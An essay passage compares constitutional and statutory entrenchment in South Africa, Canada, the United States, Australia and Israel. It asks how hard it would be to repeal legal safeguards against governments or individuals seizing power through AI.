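The elected assembly adopted its text in May 1996 with about 86 per cent of its members in favour. In September the Court refused to certify it. In its judgment (available on MalawiLII, a free online law library), the Court objected to several parts of the text, including the amendment rules. The text required a two-thirds vote in the National Assembly, which satisfied the demand for a special majority, but the Court found no special procedure. The Assembly could change most provisions without involving the other house, with no extra notice or time for reflection, and could put the change inside an unrelated bill.

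The draft gave the Bill of Rights the same protection as the rest of the constitution, and the Court held that "entrenched" had to mean more than that. It suggested involving both houses or raising the majority, but left the choice to the drafters and did not require the rights to be unamendable. The drafters added a requirement that six provinces support any amendment to the Bill of Rights, as well as the notice and waiting periods and the ban on unrelated matter, which apply to all amendments.

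The Court also rejected a clause that exempted a labour statute from constitutional review. It reasoned that drafters could put a statute into the constitution, where the amendment rules would cover it, or leave it open to challenge in court. They could not shield it from review while Parliament could still change it by ordinary vote.

### A gap in the double entrenchment

Section 74(1) covers its own amendment, so lowering the 75 per cent requirement takes the support of 75 per cent of the Assembly and six provinces. Section 74(2), which protects the Bill of Rights, has no such clause, so an amendment to it falls under the rule for "any other provision".

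The Democratic Party, a small liberal opposition party, objected to this when the revised text returned to the Court. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996) considers the two requirements separately. Removing the six-province requirement would affect the Council, so it would itself need the support of six provinces. The Court assumed, without deciding, that two thirds of the Assembly alone could change the Assembly's own threshold. It accepted that full protection "may well have been desirable" but held that the principles did not require it, and it certified the text on 4 December 1996.

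The gap matters when a party with a two-thirds majority expects to lose seats at the next election. Its 267 votes are already enough to amend the Bill of Rights, but it could also use them to lower the threshold to a simple majority. After the election, it could then amend the Bill of Rights with 201 votes and six provinces. The waiting periods have the same weakness because they are also in the least protected part of section 74. No party has tried to exploit either weakness. Adding the words "and this subsection" to section 74(2), as the drafters did in section 74(1), would have closed the larger gap, which concerns the threshold.

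### Eighteen amendments

The Department of Justice and Constitutional Development's *Amendments to the Constitution* lists eighteen amending acts from 1997 to 2023. Most changed government procedures, such as when elections are announced, how financial bills are introduced and how delegates to the National Council of Provinces are chosen. The latest made South African Sign Language an official language. None changed section 1 or the Bill of Rights.

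This is roughly what a tiered design should produce, but Parliament passed seventeen of the eighteen amendments by 2012, while the African National Congress (ANC) held at least 63 per cent of the Assembly. Parliament has passed only one since. A new constitution probably needs more correction in its early years, so the ANC's decline may not explain the whole difference. Still, the two-thirds rule may have seemed flexible mainly because one party could nearly meet it alone.

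Courts have also enforced the procedure. Part of a 2005 amendment moved the town of Matatiele from KwaZulu-Natal to the Eastern Cape. The Constitutional Court struck down that part in 2006 because KwaZulu-Natal's legislature had approved it without properly involving the public. Parliament had to pass it again.

### A two-thirds majority by defection

The ANC won 266 seats in 1999, one short of two thirds, and first passed that threshold through defections. The Constitutional Court had described this danger in its first certification judgment. At the time of that judgment, the constitution took away the seat of any member who left the party that had nominated them. Objectors said this gave parties too much control over their legislators. The Court upheld the rule, partly because defections from small parties "could enable the governing party to obtain a special majority" that did not reflect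 how people had voted.

In 2003, Parliament amended the constitution to let members change parties and keep their seats, as a government bill had proposed. Defectors had to make up at least a tenth of their old party's members of Parliament, so one person could leave a small party, but at least 27 would have had to leave the ANC together.

Defections took the ANC to 275 seats that year. It won 279 at the 2004 election, and more defections brought it to 297 by 2007, three short of the 300 it needed to change the founding values. It also governed all nine provinces, so the six-province requirement would have been little obstacle. Supermajority rules are weak against a dominant party in any country, and the ANC had also used an amendment to make the next supermajority easier to reach. Parliament restored the ban on defection in 2009.

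For about six years the ANC could have changed almost anything outside section 1 without help from another party, including the limit of two presidential terms. Abolishing that limit requires only 267 votes and no provincial approval. The party instead forced President Thabo Mbeki to resign in 2008, before his second term ended. Rivalry inside the ANC seems to have protected the term limit better than the amendment formula did.

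### The land vote of December 2021

By 2021 the ANC had 230 seats, and it wanted to make the first amendment to the Bill of Rights, changing section 25 so that the state could take land without paying for it. White South Africans own most farmland, a legacy of laws that stopped black South Africans from buying it.

SABC News reported 204 votes in favour and 145 against, which left the bill 63 short of the 267 it needed. It would still have been 37 short if every ANC member had voted for it. The Democratic Alliance (DA), the largest opposition party and successor to the Democratic Party, opposed it, as did several smaller parties that wanted to keep the existing property clause.

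The Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF) also voted against it. This radical party had 44 seats, enough to pass the bill if every ANC and EFF member had voted for it, but it wanted the state to control all land and thought the ANC's version was too weak. Its leader, Julius Malema, told the Assembly that the process was a failure and that people should take the land themselves. The two-thirds rule stopped a change that most members might have supported in some form, because its supporters could not agree on one text. Anyone trying to strengthen an entrenched AI safeguard could face the same problem.

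After the amendment failed, the ANC relied on an ordinary statute. The business group Sakeliga had warned in *Defeat of 8th Amendment only first step in stopping EWC* (2021) that Parliament could still pass a separate expropriation bill, and President Cyril Ramaphosa signed that bill in January 2025. It allows the state to pay no compensation in some cases if a court or the parties find that just. The statute needed only a simple majority, but landowners can still challenge it in court under section 25, which the amendment would have changed.

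### The arithmetic since 2024

In the May 2024 election the ANC fell to 159 seats and lost its majority for the first time since apartheid ended. The DA won 87, former president Jacob Zuma's new uMkhonto weSizwe Party won 58, and the EFF won 39.

No two parties now have enough seats between them to amend the constitution. The ANC and the DA, partners in the coalition government formed after the election, have 246, which is 21 short of the required two thirds. The ANC, Zuma's party and the EFF have 256, also too few. Without the ANC, all the other parties together have only 241, so no amendment can pass without it. The ANC, the DA and Zuma's party together have 304 seats, just over the 300 required to change the founding values.

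The provinces are now an obstacle as well. In the 2024 election, the ANC kept an outright majority in five of the nine provincial legislatures, one fewer than it needs to amend the Bill of Rights. Until then, its strength in both houses of Parliament had made the requirements in each almost equivalent.

Party competition makes a power grab by amendment much harder, but routine repairs now need the same broad agreement. Even the least protected tier requires two thirds, a high threshold for correcting a technical provision in a divided Assembly. Landau and Dixon recommend an easy procedure for most of the text, which South Africa has not had since its party system became competitive.

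### What has tested the founding values

No government has tried to amend section 1, so none has needed the 300 votes this requires. The nearest test was a court case in 2002, when the United Democratic Movement, a small opposition party, challenged the first amendments to permit defections, which applied to local councils. It argued that the amendments damaged multi-party democracy, a founding value, and therefore needed the votes of 75 per cent of the Assembly.

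The Constitutional Court upheld the amendments, holding that a democracy with proportional representation does not have to ban defection. But it struck down an ordinary statute that allowed defection in the national and provincial legislatures as well, so Parliament needed the 2003 amendment.

The ruling limited the reach of section 1. If every amendment affecting democracy needed a 75 per cent majority, the top tier would cover far more than its drafters intended. But the ruling also left a government room to weaken a founding value by amending other provisions, and no court has yet had to decide how far such amendments can go.

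Much of what a plotter would attack lies outside section 1 and the Bill of Rights, including the presidential term limit, the Assembly's five-year term, the body that recommends judges and the independence of the Electoral Commission. A draft amendment on the justice department's list would restrict how often the Assembly can vote on removing the president, which would need 267 votes. The bill would also restrict such votes against provincial premiers, and six provinces would have to approve that part. A court might decide that a change to one of these provisions amounted to an amendment of section 1, for example if the Assembly extended its own term for decades. Abolishing the presidential term limit would be harder to treat this way, since many parliamentary democracies have no term limits.

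The most damaging attack on South African institutions since 1994 involved no constitutional amendment. During Zuma's presidency, from 2009 to 2018, political allies and business associates gained influence over state companies, the tax authority and the prosecuting authority, often through appointments that the president or ministers had the power to make. An official inquiry under Judge Raymond Zondo later documented this in detail. The 75 per cent threshold for amending the founding values stayed in force throughout, but those involved did not need to amend them.

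## Canada's amendment tiers

Moving up a tier in Canada means winning over more governments, whereas in South Africa it mostly means winning more votes in the National Assembly. Canada is a federation of ten provinces and three northern territories, and each province has its own legislature. Until 1982 only the British Parliament could make major changes to the constitution, because federal and provincial politicians had failed for half a century to agree on an amending formula. Part V of the Constitution Act, 1982 supplied one, but Quebec's government never accepted it. According to CICS's *First Ministers’ Conferences 1906–2004*, an official record of leaders' meetings, Quebec was still saying at a conference in March 1987 that its premier could not take part in a process created without its consent.

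### The five procedures

Sections 38 to 45 in Part V contain five amendment procedures, and the subject of an amendment determines which one applies (Government of Canada, *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982*).

| Procedure | Who must agree | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| General (sections 38 and 42) | Both federal houses and at least seven provincial legislatures, from provinces with at least half the population of all ten | Anything the other procedures do not cover. Section 42 specifically lists the Senate's powers, the choice of senators, new provinces, and the Supreme Court apart from its composition |
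| Unanimity (section 41) | Both federal houses and all ten provincial legislatures | The offices of the monarch and the monarch's representatives; each province's guaranteed minimum of seats in the House of Commons; the use of English and French, apart from rules for particular provinces; the composition of the Supreme Court; Part V itself |
| Affected provinces (section 43) | Both federal houses and the legislature of each province concerned | Provisions that apply to some provinces but not all, such as boundaries |
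| Parliament alone (section 44) | Parliament, by ordinary act | The federal executive, the Senate and the House of Commons, unless section 41 or 42 applies |
| A province alone (section 45) | The province's legislature, by ordinary act | The province's own constitution, unless section 41 applies |

The general procedure is usually called 7/50 (Government of Canada, *Procedure for Amending the Constitution of Canada*). Its population threshold protects the largest provinces. Ontario and Quebec together have about three fifths of the population, so no amendment can pass without at least one of them. The seven-province threshold protects smaller provinces, because any four provinces can block an amendment, and the four smallest together have less than 7 per cent of the population.

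The Senate, whose members the prime minister in effect appoints, can only delay an amendment that needs provincial consent. If the Senate has not agreed within 180 days of the House of Commons approving the amendment, the Commons can vote again and go ahead without the Senate, so senators cannot veto reform of their own chamber.

Part V is also doubly entrenched, because changing any of its procedures requires the consent of all ten provinces. South Africa's drafters explicitly gave this kind of protection only to the procedure for amending the founding values.

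### Which procedure a clause on AI would need

Suppose Canadians wanted a new clause forbidding any government to put the whole population under AI surveillance. Section 41 does not list this subject, so the general procedure would apply. Because the clause would also limit what provinces could do, for example with their own police, it would fall under section 38's special rules for amendments that reduce provincial powers. Each federal house and each of the seven legislatures would have to approve it by a majority of all its members. A province could opt out by passing a resolution of dissent before the amendment took effect.

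Since seven provinces must approve, at most three could opt out. But one of them could be Ontario, which has nearly two fifths of the population. The governments most tempted to opt out would be those that wanted the surveillance.

The drafters could avoid the opt-out by restricting only the federal executive. Parliament acting alone could then probably add the clause under section 44. This would be much quicker, but a later Parliament could remove the clause just as quickly.

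If the clause gave the Supreme Court a new duty to inspect government AI systems, section 42 would require the consent of seven provinces with half the population, and no province could opt out. Reserving one of the Court's nine seats for a judge with technical training would change the Court's composition, which requires the consent of all ten provinces. Prince Edward Island, with less than half a per cent of the population, could veto that change.

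A ban on military AI that obeys one commander might need unanimity too. The Constitution Act, 1867 gives command of the armed forces to the monarch, so an opponent could argue that the ban altered the monarch's office. An amendment that combined several of these provisions would need to satisfy the strictest rule that applied to any of them.

### The three-year limit and Meech Lake

Section 39 sets a minimum and a maximum time for the general procedure. The Governor General, who brings an amendment into force by proclamation, must wait a year after the first legislature or federal house adopts it, unless every province has already voted for or against it. The proposal lapses after three years. In the United States, by contrast, the states finished ratifying the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1992, more than two hundred years after Congress proposed it.

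The three-year limit applies only to the general procedure, so an amendment that needs unanimity under section 41 has no ratification deadline. The Meech Lake Accord included subjects from both procedures, so it needed every province's approval within three years.

Prime Minister Brian Mulroney and the ten premiers negotiated the Meech Lake Accord in the spring of 1987 to bring Quebec into the constitutional settlement. The accord would have recognised Quebec as a distinct society and given provinces a role in choosing senators and Supreme Court judges. It also covered immigration, federal spending and changes to the amending formula. Some of these changes needed the approval of only seven provinces, but the leaders kept them all in one package. The Library of Parliament (1991) explains that the package needed the approval of all ten provincial legislatures. Quebec's legislature approved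 it first, on 23 June 1987, which set the deadline for the others at 23 June 1990.

Before that date, voters had replaced the governments of New Brunswick, Manitoba and Newfoundland, the three provinces whose approval was still missing in late May 1990. Newfoundland's legislature had approved the accord under its previous premier and then withdrawn its approval, which section 46 allows at any time before proclamation. After a week of talks in June, the three premiers promised to seek a decision in time. New Brunswick approved the accord. In Manitoba, it could reach a vote in time only if every member of the legislature agreed to shorten the usual procedure. Elijah Harper, an Oji-Cree member who objected to the accord's neglect of Indigenous peoples, refused. Newfoundland's premier then called off his province's vote.

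Legislatures representing about 94 per cent of Canadians had approved the Meech Lake Accord when it lapsed. The delay let elections intervene, as delays in amendment rules should, but because the accord needed unanimous approval, a change of government in any one province was enough to undo it.

### Charlottetown

Territorial leaders and four national Indigenous organisations joined the talks for the next attempt. The heads of delegation met for 27 days in the spring and summer of 1992, according to the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the federal cabinet. In August, the leaders agreed at Charlottetown on a package that covered the Senate, federal and provincial powers, Indigenous self-government and the amending formula.

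The Charlottetown Accord then went to a national referendum, which Part V did not require. On 26 October 1992 about 55 per cent of voters rejected it, with majorities against it in six provinces, so the legislatures never had to decide. Alberta and British Columbia also passed laws in the early 1990s requiring a provincial referendum before their legislatures could approve an amendment, which makes amendments harder to pass in practice than under Part V alone.

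### The review that section 49 required

Section 49 of Part V required the prime minister to convene a conference with the premiers within fifteen years, by 17 April 1997, to review the amending procedures. In a letter of 8 June 1996, Jean Chrétien told the premiers that it was "not clear" whether the Meech Lake and Charlottetown talks had already met this requirement (Prime Minister's Office, *Correspondence relating to the First Ministers' Meeting*, 1996). He put the amending formula on the agenda for 21 June, in a morning session that also covered general reform of the federation.

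Chrétien told the House of Commons that he expected the discussion of the amending formula to take an hour, that Quebec's premier did not want to talk about it, and that any change needed unanimity, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. In another exchange on the same site, an opposition member pointed out that the Charlottetown talks had spent several days on the formula and produced a proposal that all eleven governments accepted. The member asked how half an hour could count as a review if those talks did not.

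The leaders' discussion at their meeting on 20 and 21 June 1996 officially counted as the conference required by section 49. CICS records that the discussion was "of very short duration" and that the leaders did not decide how to continue it. In an endnote to section 49, the Government of Canada says that the meeting took place. This ended the duty, because the section required only one conference, with no report, vote or later review.

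An earlier conference that the constitution required had achieved more. Under section 37, the prime minister had to meet the premiers within a year of April 1982, with Indigenous representatives present, to discuss Indigenous rights. The conference, held in March 1983, led to an amendment protecting rights under land claims agreements and guaranteeing those rights equally to men and women. The amendment also required more conferences, the last of which ended in March 1987 without agreement on self-government.

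Two differences probably explain the contrast between 1983 and 1996. In 1983, most of the governments wanted a specific change, and they needed only seven provinces to adopt it. Section 49 required the leaders to review a part of the constitution that they could change only unanimously, and Quebec had already said no.

The 1983 amendment is the only one that has ever passed under the general procedure.

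### Extra vetoes by ordinary statute

Four months before the 1996 conference, Parliament had made the general procedure harder to use. Quebec had come within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty in October 1995, and Chrétien had promised it a veto over constitutional change. Writing a veto into Part V would have required the consent of all ten provinces. Instead, the *Regional Veto Act* (1996) barred federal ministers from proposing an amendment in Parliament until a majority of provinces has agreed, including Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia, two Atlantic provinces and two Prairie provinces. Each pair must have at least half of its region's population. Alberta has more than half of the Prairie population, so it also has a veto, although the act does not name it.

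The act exempts amendments that a province can already veto or opt out of. It would therefore not apply to the surveillance clause, which provinces could opt out of, but it would apply to a clause giving the Supreme Court a new duty to inspect AI. That clause would need the consent of Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia, Alberta and three other provinces.

These extra vetoes are weaker than the ones in Part V. Parliament can repeal the act by simple majority, and the act binds only ministers, so an ordinary member could still propose an amendment without regional consent. No government has repealed it, perhaps because that would openly take a veto away from Quebec.

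### The Supreme Court's two opinions of 2014

In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada twice stopped Prime Minister Stephen Harper's government from making changes that the government thought Parliament could make alone. Both cases were references, in which the government asks the Court for its opinion on a legal question.

A dispute over appointments to the Supreme Court of Canada began when Prime Minister Stephen Harper appointed Marc Nadon, a federal appeal judge, to one of the three seats reserved for Quebec. The Supreme Court Act, an ordinary federal statute, limits who can fill those seats, and Nadon was a former member of the Quebec bar. After a lawyer challenged the appointment, the government used a budget bill to declare that former members qualified. The University of Toronto's *2014 SCC 21* reports that the majority found Nadon ineligible because the judge must be a current member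 of the Quebec bar or of one of the province's superior courts. Changing that rule would alter the Court's composition and so require the consent of all ten provinces. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference Re Supreme Court Act* (2014) adds that describing the new section as a declaration of existing law made no difference.

In South Africa in the 1950s, Strijdom enlarged the highest court by ordinary act and then won his case there, whereas Harper could not change the qualifications for three seats on Canada's Supreme Court. But this protection is limited, because the federal cabinet still chooses the judges, and a prime minister who stays in office long enough can lawfully fill most of the Court. The judges were also deciding who could join them, and they relied on a statute that is not on the constitution's list of its own texts.

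The other reference concerned the Senate. Harper wanted to limit senators' terms and hold "consultative" elections, whose winners the prime minister would consider for appointment. He also asked how the Senate could be abolished. The government argued that the elections would not change the constitution's wording on appointments. The Court considered their effect instead and found that they would change the method of choosing senators, which section 42 protects.

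The Court's answers, reproduced in Pushor Mitchell's *Senate Reform*, assigned the proposed reforms to four amendment procedures. Elections and term limits needed the consent of seven provinces with at least half the population, and abolition needed the consent of all ten. Parliament alone could repeal the requirement that a senator be worth at least $4,000, but fully repealing a related rule on owning land also needed Quebec's consent, because a separate version of that rule applies to Quebec's senators. The $4,000 figure was set in 1867 and was still in force at the time of the ruling, so an easy amendment procedure does not guarantee that legislators will update a number.

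Justin Trudeau, the next prime minister, changed Senate appointments without an amendment. In 2016 his government set up an advisory board to recommend independent candidates. This did not require any province's consent because the prime minister still chooses the senators. For the same reason, a later prime minister can ignore or abolish the board.

### Changes that went around the general procedure

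Governments have had much more success with amendments that fewer of them must approve. They have amended the constitution eight times since 1982 under section 43, which requires the consent of only Parliament and the affected provinces. Newfoundland used it three times between 1987 and 1998 to change the terms on which it funded church schools, and the last amendment ended the churches' control of them. Quebec used it in 1997 to remove constitutional protections for Protestant and Catholic schools. In 2022 Parliament and Saskatchewan repealed a tax exemption for the Canadian Pacific Railway that had been in the province's founding statute since 1905.

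Since 2022, provinces have also begun to add to the text of the Constitution Act, 1867 on their own. Guénette (2026), in *What Powers Does Quebec Have over Its Internal Constitutional Order*, links this to the deadlock in negotiations between governments. One ordinary Quebec law added that Quebecers form a nation and that French is the province's only official language, and another ended its legislators' duty to swear allegiance to the king. Saskatchewan added a section in 2023 asserting its autonomy, particularly over natural resources. Provinces have also made more use of the notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature override some constitutional rights for five years at a time.

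Quebec's two changes touch on language and the monarchy, subjects on which section 41 requires unanimity. Section 41 prevails over section 45 where they conflict, so it is doubtful how much a province can achieve this way. The Government of Canada prints the new sections in its official text but says in the endnotes only that they "aim to amend" the provincial constitution.

Alberta instead held a referendum meant to start a negotiation. In October 2021 more than 60 per cent of voters supported removing equalization, the system of federal payments to poorer provinces, from the constitution. That change would need the support of seven provinces, some of which receive the payments. Guénette notes that Alberta's government did not try to open talks.

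Even the easiest procedure does not guarantee that an amendment will pass. In October 2025 Quebec's government introduced a bill, needing only a simple majority, to create a single written constitution for the province. CTV News' *Justice minister introduces amendments to Quebec’s draft constitution* lists some of the bill's proposed additions to the 1867 Act, including state secularism and the civil law tradition. The governing party had the votes and could have cut off debate. It dropped the bill in June 2026, a day before the legislature's summer break, after two opposition parties resisted it in committee, according to CTV News' *CAQ abandons controversial Quebec constitution bill*. The justice minister blamed a lack of time and opposition obstruction, according to JURIST's *Québec’s ruling party abandons bill to create a constitution* (2026). Guénette had warned three months earlier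 that such a constitution would need broad consensus to succeed, even if the law did not require it.

### Protecting the federal bargain or freezing it

There is a good case that the unanimity rule has worked. Quebec has less than a quarter of the population, so under 7/50 the other provinces could outvote it on language or on its seats at the Supreme Court. Section 41 prevents this by requiring every province to agree. In the Nadon case, the rule stopped a government with a majority in both federal houses, and Harper accepted the ruling and appointed someone else.

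It is harder to prove that the formula blocked changes most people wanted. Voters themselves rejected the Charlottetown package, so it does not support that claim. Meech Lake is better evidence, since eight legislatures approved it and parts of it needed only seven provinces. But Part V did not force the leaders to bundle those parts with the rest, and legislatures are an imperfect guide to public opinion. Senate reformers have long disagreed about whether to elect the Senate or abolish it, much as South African parties disagreed about how to change the property clause. A lower threshold might have let one side win, though not necessarily the more popular one.

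The general procedure, which covers every subject not assigned to another procedure, is a harder problem. It has succeeded only once in more than four decades, so it is far from the easy default that Landau and Dixon recommend. The subjects that require unanimity also have little to do with the democratic core that Landau and Dixon would protect, because the drafters were protecting provinces from one another and the two official languages from a majority. The rights to vote and to speak freely fall under the general procedure, alongside the rules for choosing senators.

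An AI safeguard adopted under 7/50 would therefore be very hard for a would-be autocrat to repeal, but nearly as hard for its supporters to correct. If its definition of AI proved too narrow, they would have to win over seven legislatures again within three years, as well as voters in Alberta and British Columbia if those provinces were among the seven.

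## Whether an ordinary statute can be made hard to repeal

Few people who want an AI safeguard can hope to amend a constitution, and most safeguards that legislators have proposed would be ordinary statutes. Drafters may therefore want to make the statute itself hard to repeal. Suppose Congress banned military AI that carries out one person's illegal orders, and required a two-thirds vote in both houses to repeal the ban. The ban could be valid, but the two-thirds requirement would almost certainly have no force, because American law does not let one legislature bind the next.

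### The rule against binding later legislatures

In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the US Supreme Court let Ohio's legislature move the seat of Mahoning County from Canfield, although an earlier statute had "permanently established" it there. The Court reasoned that every legislature has the same power as its predecessors, "neither more nor less", and must be free to respond to changing circumstances. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, describe this rule against legislative entrenchment as the consensus among constitutional theorists, though legislatures have rarely tested it.

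When two statutes conflict, courts apply the later one. A majority could therefore repeal the AI ban and its two-thirds clause together.

The rule came from Britain, where it followed from the supremacy of Parliament. That reasoning fits badly in a country whose legislature is subordinate to a constitution, so American lawyers have offered other reasons. One is that a later legislature usually knows more than an earlier one, which matters a great deal for a subject like AI. Another is that voters who change their minds should be able to change the law. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe told Congress in the 1970s that only a constitutional amendment can "truly bind the future", and that lawmakers must keep in mind the difference between an amendment and a bill.

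### Posner and Vermeule's challenge

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that courts and scholars should discard the rule against entrenchment. They first address whether entrenchment is logically possible. Suppose a statute bans bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban. A simple majority could repeal the two-thirds requirement first, and then the ban. A further clause protecting that requirement would not help, because the majority could start by repealing that clause. Posner and Vermeule's solution is double entrenchment, a single clause that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal either the ban or the clause itself.

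A majority could still evade the bicycle ban without repealing it. It might declare that two-wheelers made after 1900 are "shmicycles", order the park police to concentrate on litter, cut the property tax of anyone fined for cycling, or close the park and reopen it as a recreational area. Posner and Vermeule reply that judges deal with evasion under every kind of law, and that entrenchment adds nothing new. That is fair, but some laws are easier to evade than others. Most people can recognize a bicycle, but there is no such agreement about what counts as an AI system or when a system obeys one person, so a redefinition meant to evade an AI statute could look like a sensible technical update.

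They also find that the Constitution's text lists several specific limits on Congress, such as the ban on retroactive criminal laws, but does not forbid entrenchment. Nobody doubts that Congress may write a sunset clause, which prevents a later Congress from keeping a law by doing nothing. An entrenching clause prevents a later Congress from repealing a law by majority vote, and they see no good reason to treat it so differently.

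They answer the democratic objection by arguing that every law burdens later majorities. A legislature that disliked cyclists could replace a park's concrete paths with gravel, and a later majority that wanted bicycles back would have to pay for new concrete. They ask why the two-thirds clause should be unlawful if the gravel is lawful. Entrenchment also has uses. A government that can't easily repudiate its debts can borrow more cheaply, and rival politicians can make promises to each other that will outlast the next election.

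### The replies

Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, objects that Posner and Vermeule never settle whether courts should enforce an entrenched law. They explicitly take no position, and say a later legislature would be bound either way. One of their own examples shows how much court enforcement matters. The US Senate's rules require sixty votes to end most debates, and another rule keeps the rules in force until the Senate changes them by the prescribed procedure. Together these form a self-protecting clause, and in 1975 the Senate accepted that a simple majority could not close a debate. In 2013, however, 52 senators voted to reinterpret the rule, without changing its text, so that a simple majority could end debate on most nominations, and no court intervened.

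Other critics worry about who would use the power to entrench. Levinson and Sachs collect scenarios such as a defeated party that entrenches its whole programme in its last weeks in office, and a ten-year ban on funding nuclear weapons that becomes law just before a threat that only those weapons could deter. Roberts and Chemerinsky, among others, argue in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003) that entrenchment would magnify the damage an extreme majority could do. Posner and Vermeule answer that a reckless majority can already abolish the army or give away the treasury. Their answer seems weakest for a power grab. A faction that briefly controlled Congress could give the president sole command of the government's AI systems and require a two-thirds vote to take it back. Without entrenchment, the next majority could at least repeal the statute.

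Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, presume that entrenching a law is desirable only if the legislature enacted it by the same supermajority that repeal would require. The larger vote should produce better laws, which compensates for the difficulty of repealing them. This test would stop a narrow majority from entrenching one person's command of AI, but would allow a safeguard that both parties supported. They also think that the Constitution forbids Congress to entrench statutes, so on their view the test can guide people designing an amendment procedure, but Congress could not use it to protect a statute today.

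### Rules about how later laws are made

Australian law offers a narrower route. In 1929 the New South Wales Parliament added section 7A to the state's Constitution Act, a statute that, despite its name, Parliament could mostly change in the ordinary way. Section 7A required voters to approve any bill to abolish the Legislative Council, the upper house, before the bill could go to the governor for assent. The same rule applied to any bill to repeal section 7A itself.

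Jack Lang became premier the next year. According to Allens, the law firm that represented his opponents, he wanted to spend his way out of the Depression and suspend interest payments on British loans. His government put forward two bills, one to repeal section 7A and one to abolish the Council, and planned no referendum on either. Two members of the Council, Trethowan and Playfair, sued.

Lang lost in three courts. The High Court of Australia (1931) relied on a British statute of 1865 that ranked above the state's own laws. The statute let colonial legislatures change their own "constitution, powers, and procedure", provided that they used whatever "manner and form" the existing law required. Section 7A was such a requirement, so the state's Parliament had to follow it until it lawfully repealed that section. One judge, Rich, added that section 7A had in effect made the voters part of the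 legislature for this purpose. On final appeal in London, the Privy Council's *Attorney-General (N.S.W.) v. Trethowan* (1932) confirmed the result, a few weeks after the governor had dismissed Lang.

The courts said that one Parliament could prescribe the procedure its successors must follow to abolish the Council, but did not say that it could forbid them to abolish it. The procedure worked because it also applied to its own repeal, as Posner and Vermeule's bicycle clause does. South African judges reasoned in a similar way when they protected the Cape voters in 1952.

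Loveland's *Assessing the Legitimacy of Referendums as a Vehicle for Constitutional Amendment* compares Queensland with New South Wales. A 1908 Queensland law allowed, but did not require, the government to hold a referendum on a bill that the upper house had rejected in two successive sessions. Queenslanders voted in 1917 to keep their upper house, but the government then appointed enough new members to it to win a vote for abolition, which took effect in 1922. In New South Wales, the government needed a referendum to abolish the upper house, and voters decided in 1961 to keep it.

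### Israel's missing second lock

Israel has a series of Basic Laws instead of a single written constitution. The Knesset, its 120-member parliament, can generally pass them like any other law. Some contain clauses that require a larger majority for amendment, and Posner and Vermeule note that in the *Bergman* case, filed in 1969, Israel's Supreme Court upheld the Knesset's power to write such clauses.

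Article 6 of the Basic Law on Jerusalem forbids the transfer of authority over the city to a foreign body. Since 2018, changing it has taken 80 votes. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* points out that article 7, which contains this requirement, can itself be changed with only 61. A government with 61 votes could therefore remove the 80-vote requirement first and then change article 6, much as a South African government could first remove the threshold that protects the Bill of Rights.

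This gap matters less in Israel because few politicians there would want to be seen removing the protection of Jerusalem. The 2018 amendment passed by 64 votes to 51, so it would have failed Rappaport and McGinnis's test, and there is a case for letting 61 members undo what 64 did. An AI safeguard would have no comparable emotional hold on voters, so its opponents could present the first step as a tidying of parliamentary procedure and delay the repeal itself until the public had lost interest.

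### A lock that held

Western Australia's Electoral Distribution Act 1947 required an absolute majority of each house, meaning more than half of all its members, for any bill to amend the act. In 2001 a new government wanted to change the distribution of seats, under which a country vote counted for roughly twice as much as a city vote. It did not have an absolute majority in the upper house, so it proposed to repeal the act and put new rules in a different statute, arguing that a repeal was not an amendment.

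In the *Marquet* case of 2003, the High Court of Australia enforced a rule that made a Western Australian statute harder to repeal. Johnston, in *Attorney General (WA) v Marquet*, writes that the decision reversed a 25-year trend in how the state's "manner and form" rules, which govern how certain laws must be passed, were interpreted. Those interpretations had left the state's Parliament almost unrestrained. But rules of this kind protect whatever law they are attached to, and this one protected an unequal voting system from a government that wanted to equalise it.

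Manner and form requirements do little to protect most AI safeguards from repeal. In the Australian states, they apply only to laws about the legislature's own constitution, powers and procedure. A rule that forbade a state parliament to delegate its votes to an AI system might qualify, but a ban on armed police drones would not. American drafters cannot use manner and form requirements because no higher statute requires Congress to follow its own earlier procedures.

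### State constitutions and voters' statutes

American drafters could put a clause against AI power grabs in a state constitution. State constitutions are much easier to amend than the federal one, and the states that Dixon and Holden studied averaged more than one amendment a year. In every state except Delaware, amendments go to the voters, usually after the legislature has proposed them, and in most states a simple majority is enough. Such a clause could realistically be adopted within a few years, and outside Delaware the legislature could not remove it alone.

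Some states also let voters pass ordinary statutes that the legislature cannot freely repeal. In California, the legislature needs the voters' approval to change such a statute unless the statute allows changes without it. The privacy law that Californians passed in 2020 lets a simple majority of the legislature amend it, so long as the amendments further the law's stated purpose. That is close to what an AI safeguard needs, although a court has to decide which amendments further the purpose.

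These tools could restrain a governor, the state police and state agencies, but not the president or the armed forces. A valid federal statute also overrides state law, including state constitutions. A governor popular enough to win a referendum could remove the protection by the same easy procedure that created it.

### Entrenchment by practical means

A law can be hard to repeal without any special voting rule. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, argues that formal entrenchment is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a rule last. He and Sachs later described functional entrenchment, their term for the other ways politicians achieve the same result. Their best example is Social Security, the American public pension, which Roosevelt boasted no "damn politician" could ever scrap. Before it existed, older Americans had little political power. Their pensions gave them a reason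 to organise and the resources to do it, and politicians became afraid to touch the programme.

A rule against AI power grabs makes everyone a little safer but pays nobody, and nothing visible happens when it works. Its opponents would be few, well organised and possibly in government already. Climate law has a similar problem, and Levinson and Sachs describe a plan for it by the legal scholar Richard Lazarus. He rejected an unrepealable climate statute as legally doubtful and too rigid. He proposed tradable emissions permits instead, because companies that had paid for permits would fight to keep the law that gave the permits value.

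The nearest AI equivalent might be a requirement that developers hire licensed outside auditors, who would then have a financial reason to defend the law. But a government could make the audits worthless while leaving the auditors' fees intact. Rival developers and senior officers are more promising allies because they are already organised and would lose a great deal if one company or one leader gained exclusive control of the best systems. A reporting rule that also let them see evidence of such control would give them something concrete to protect.

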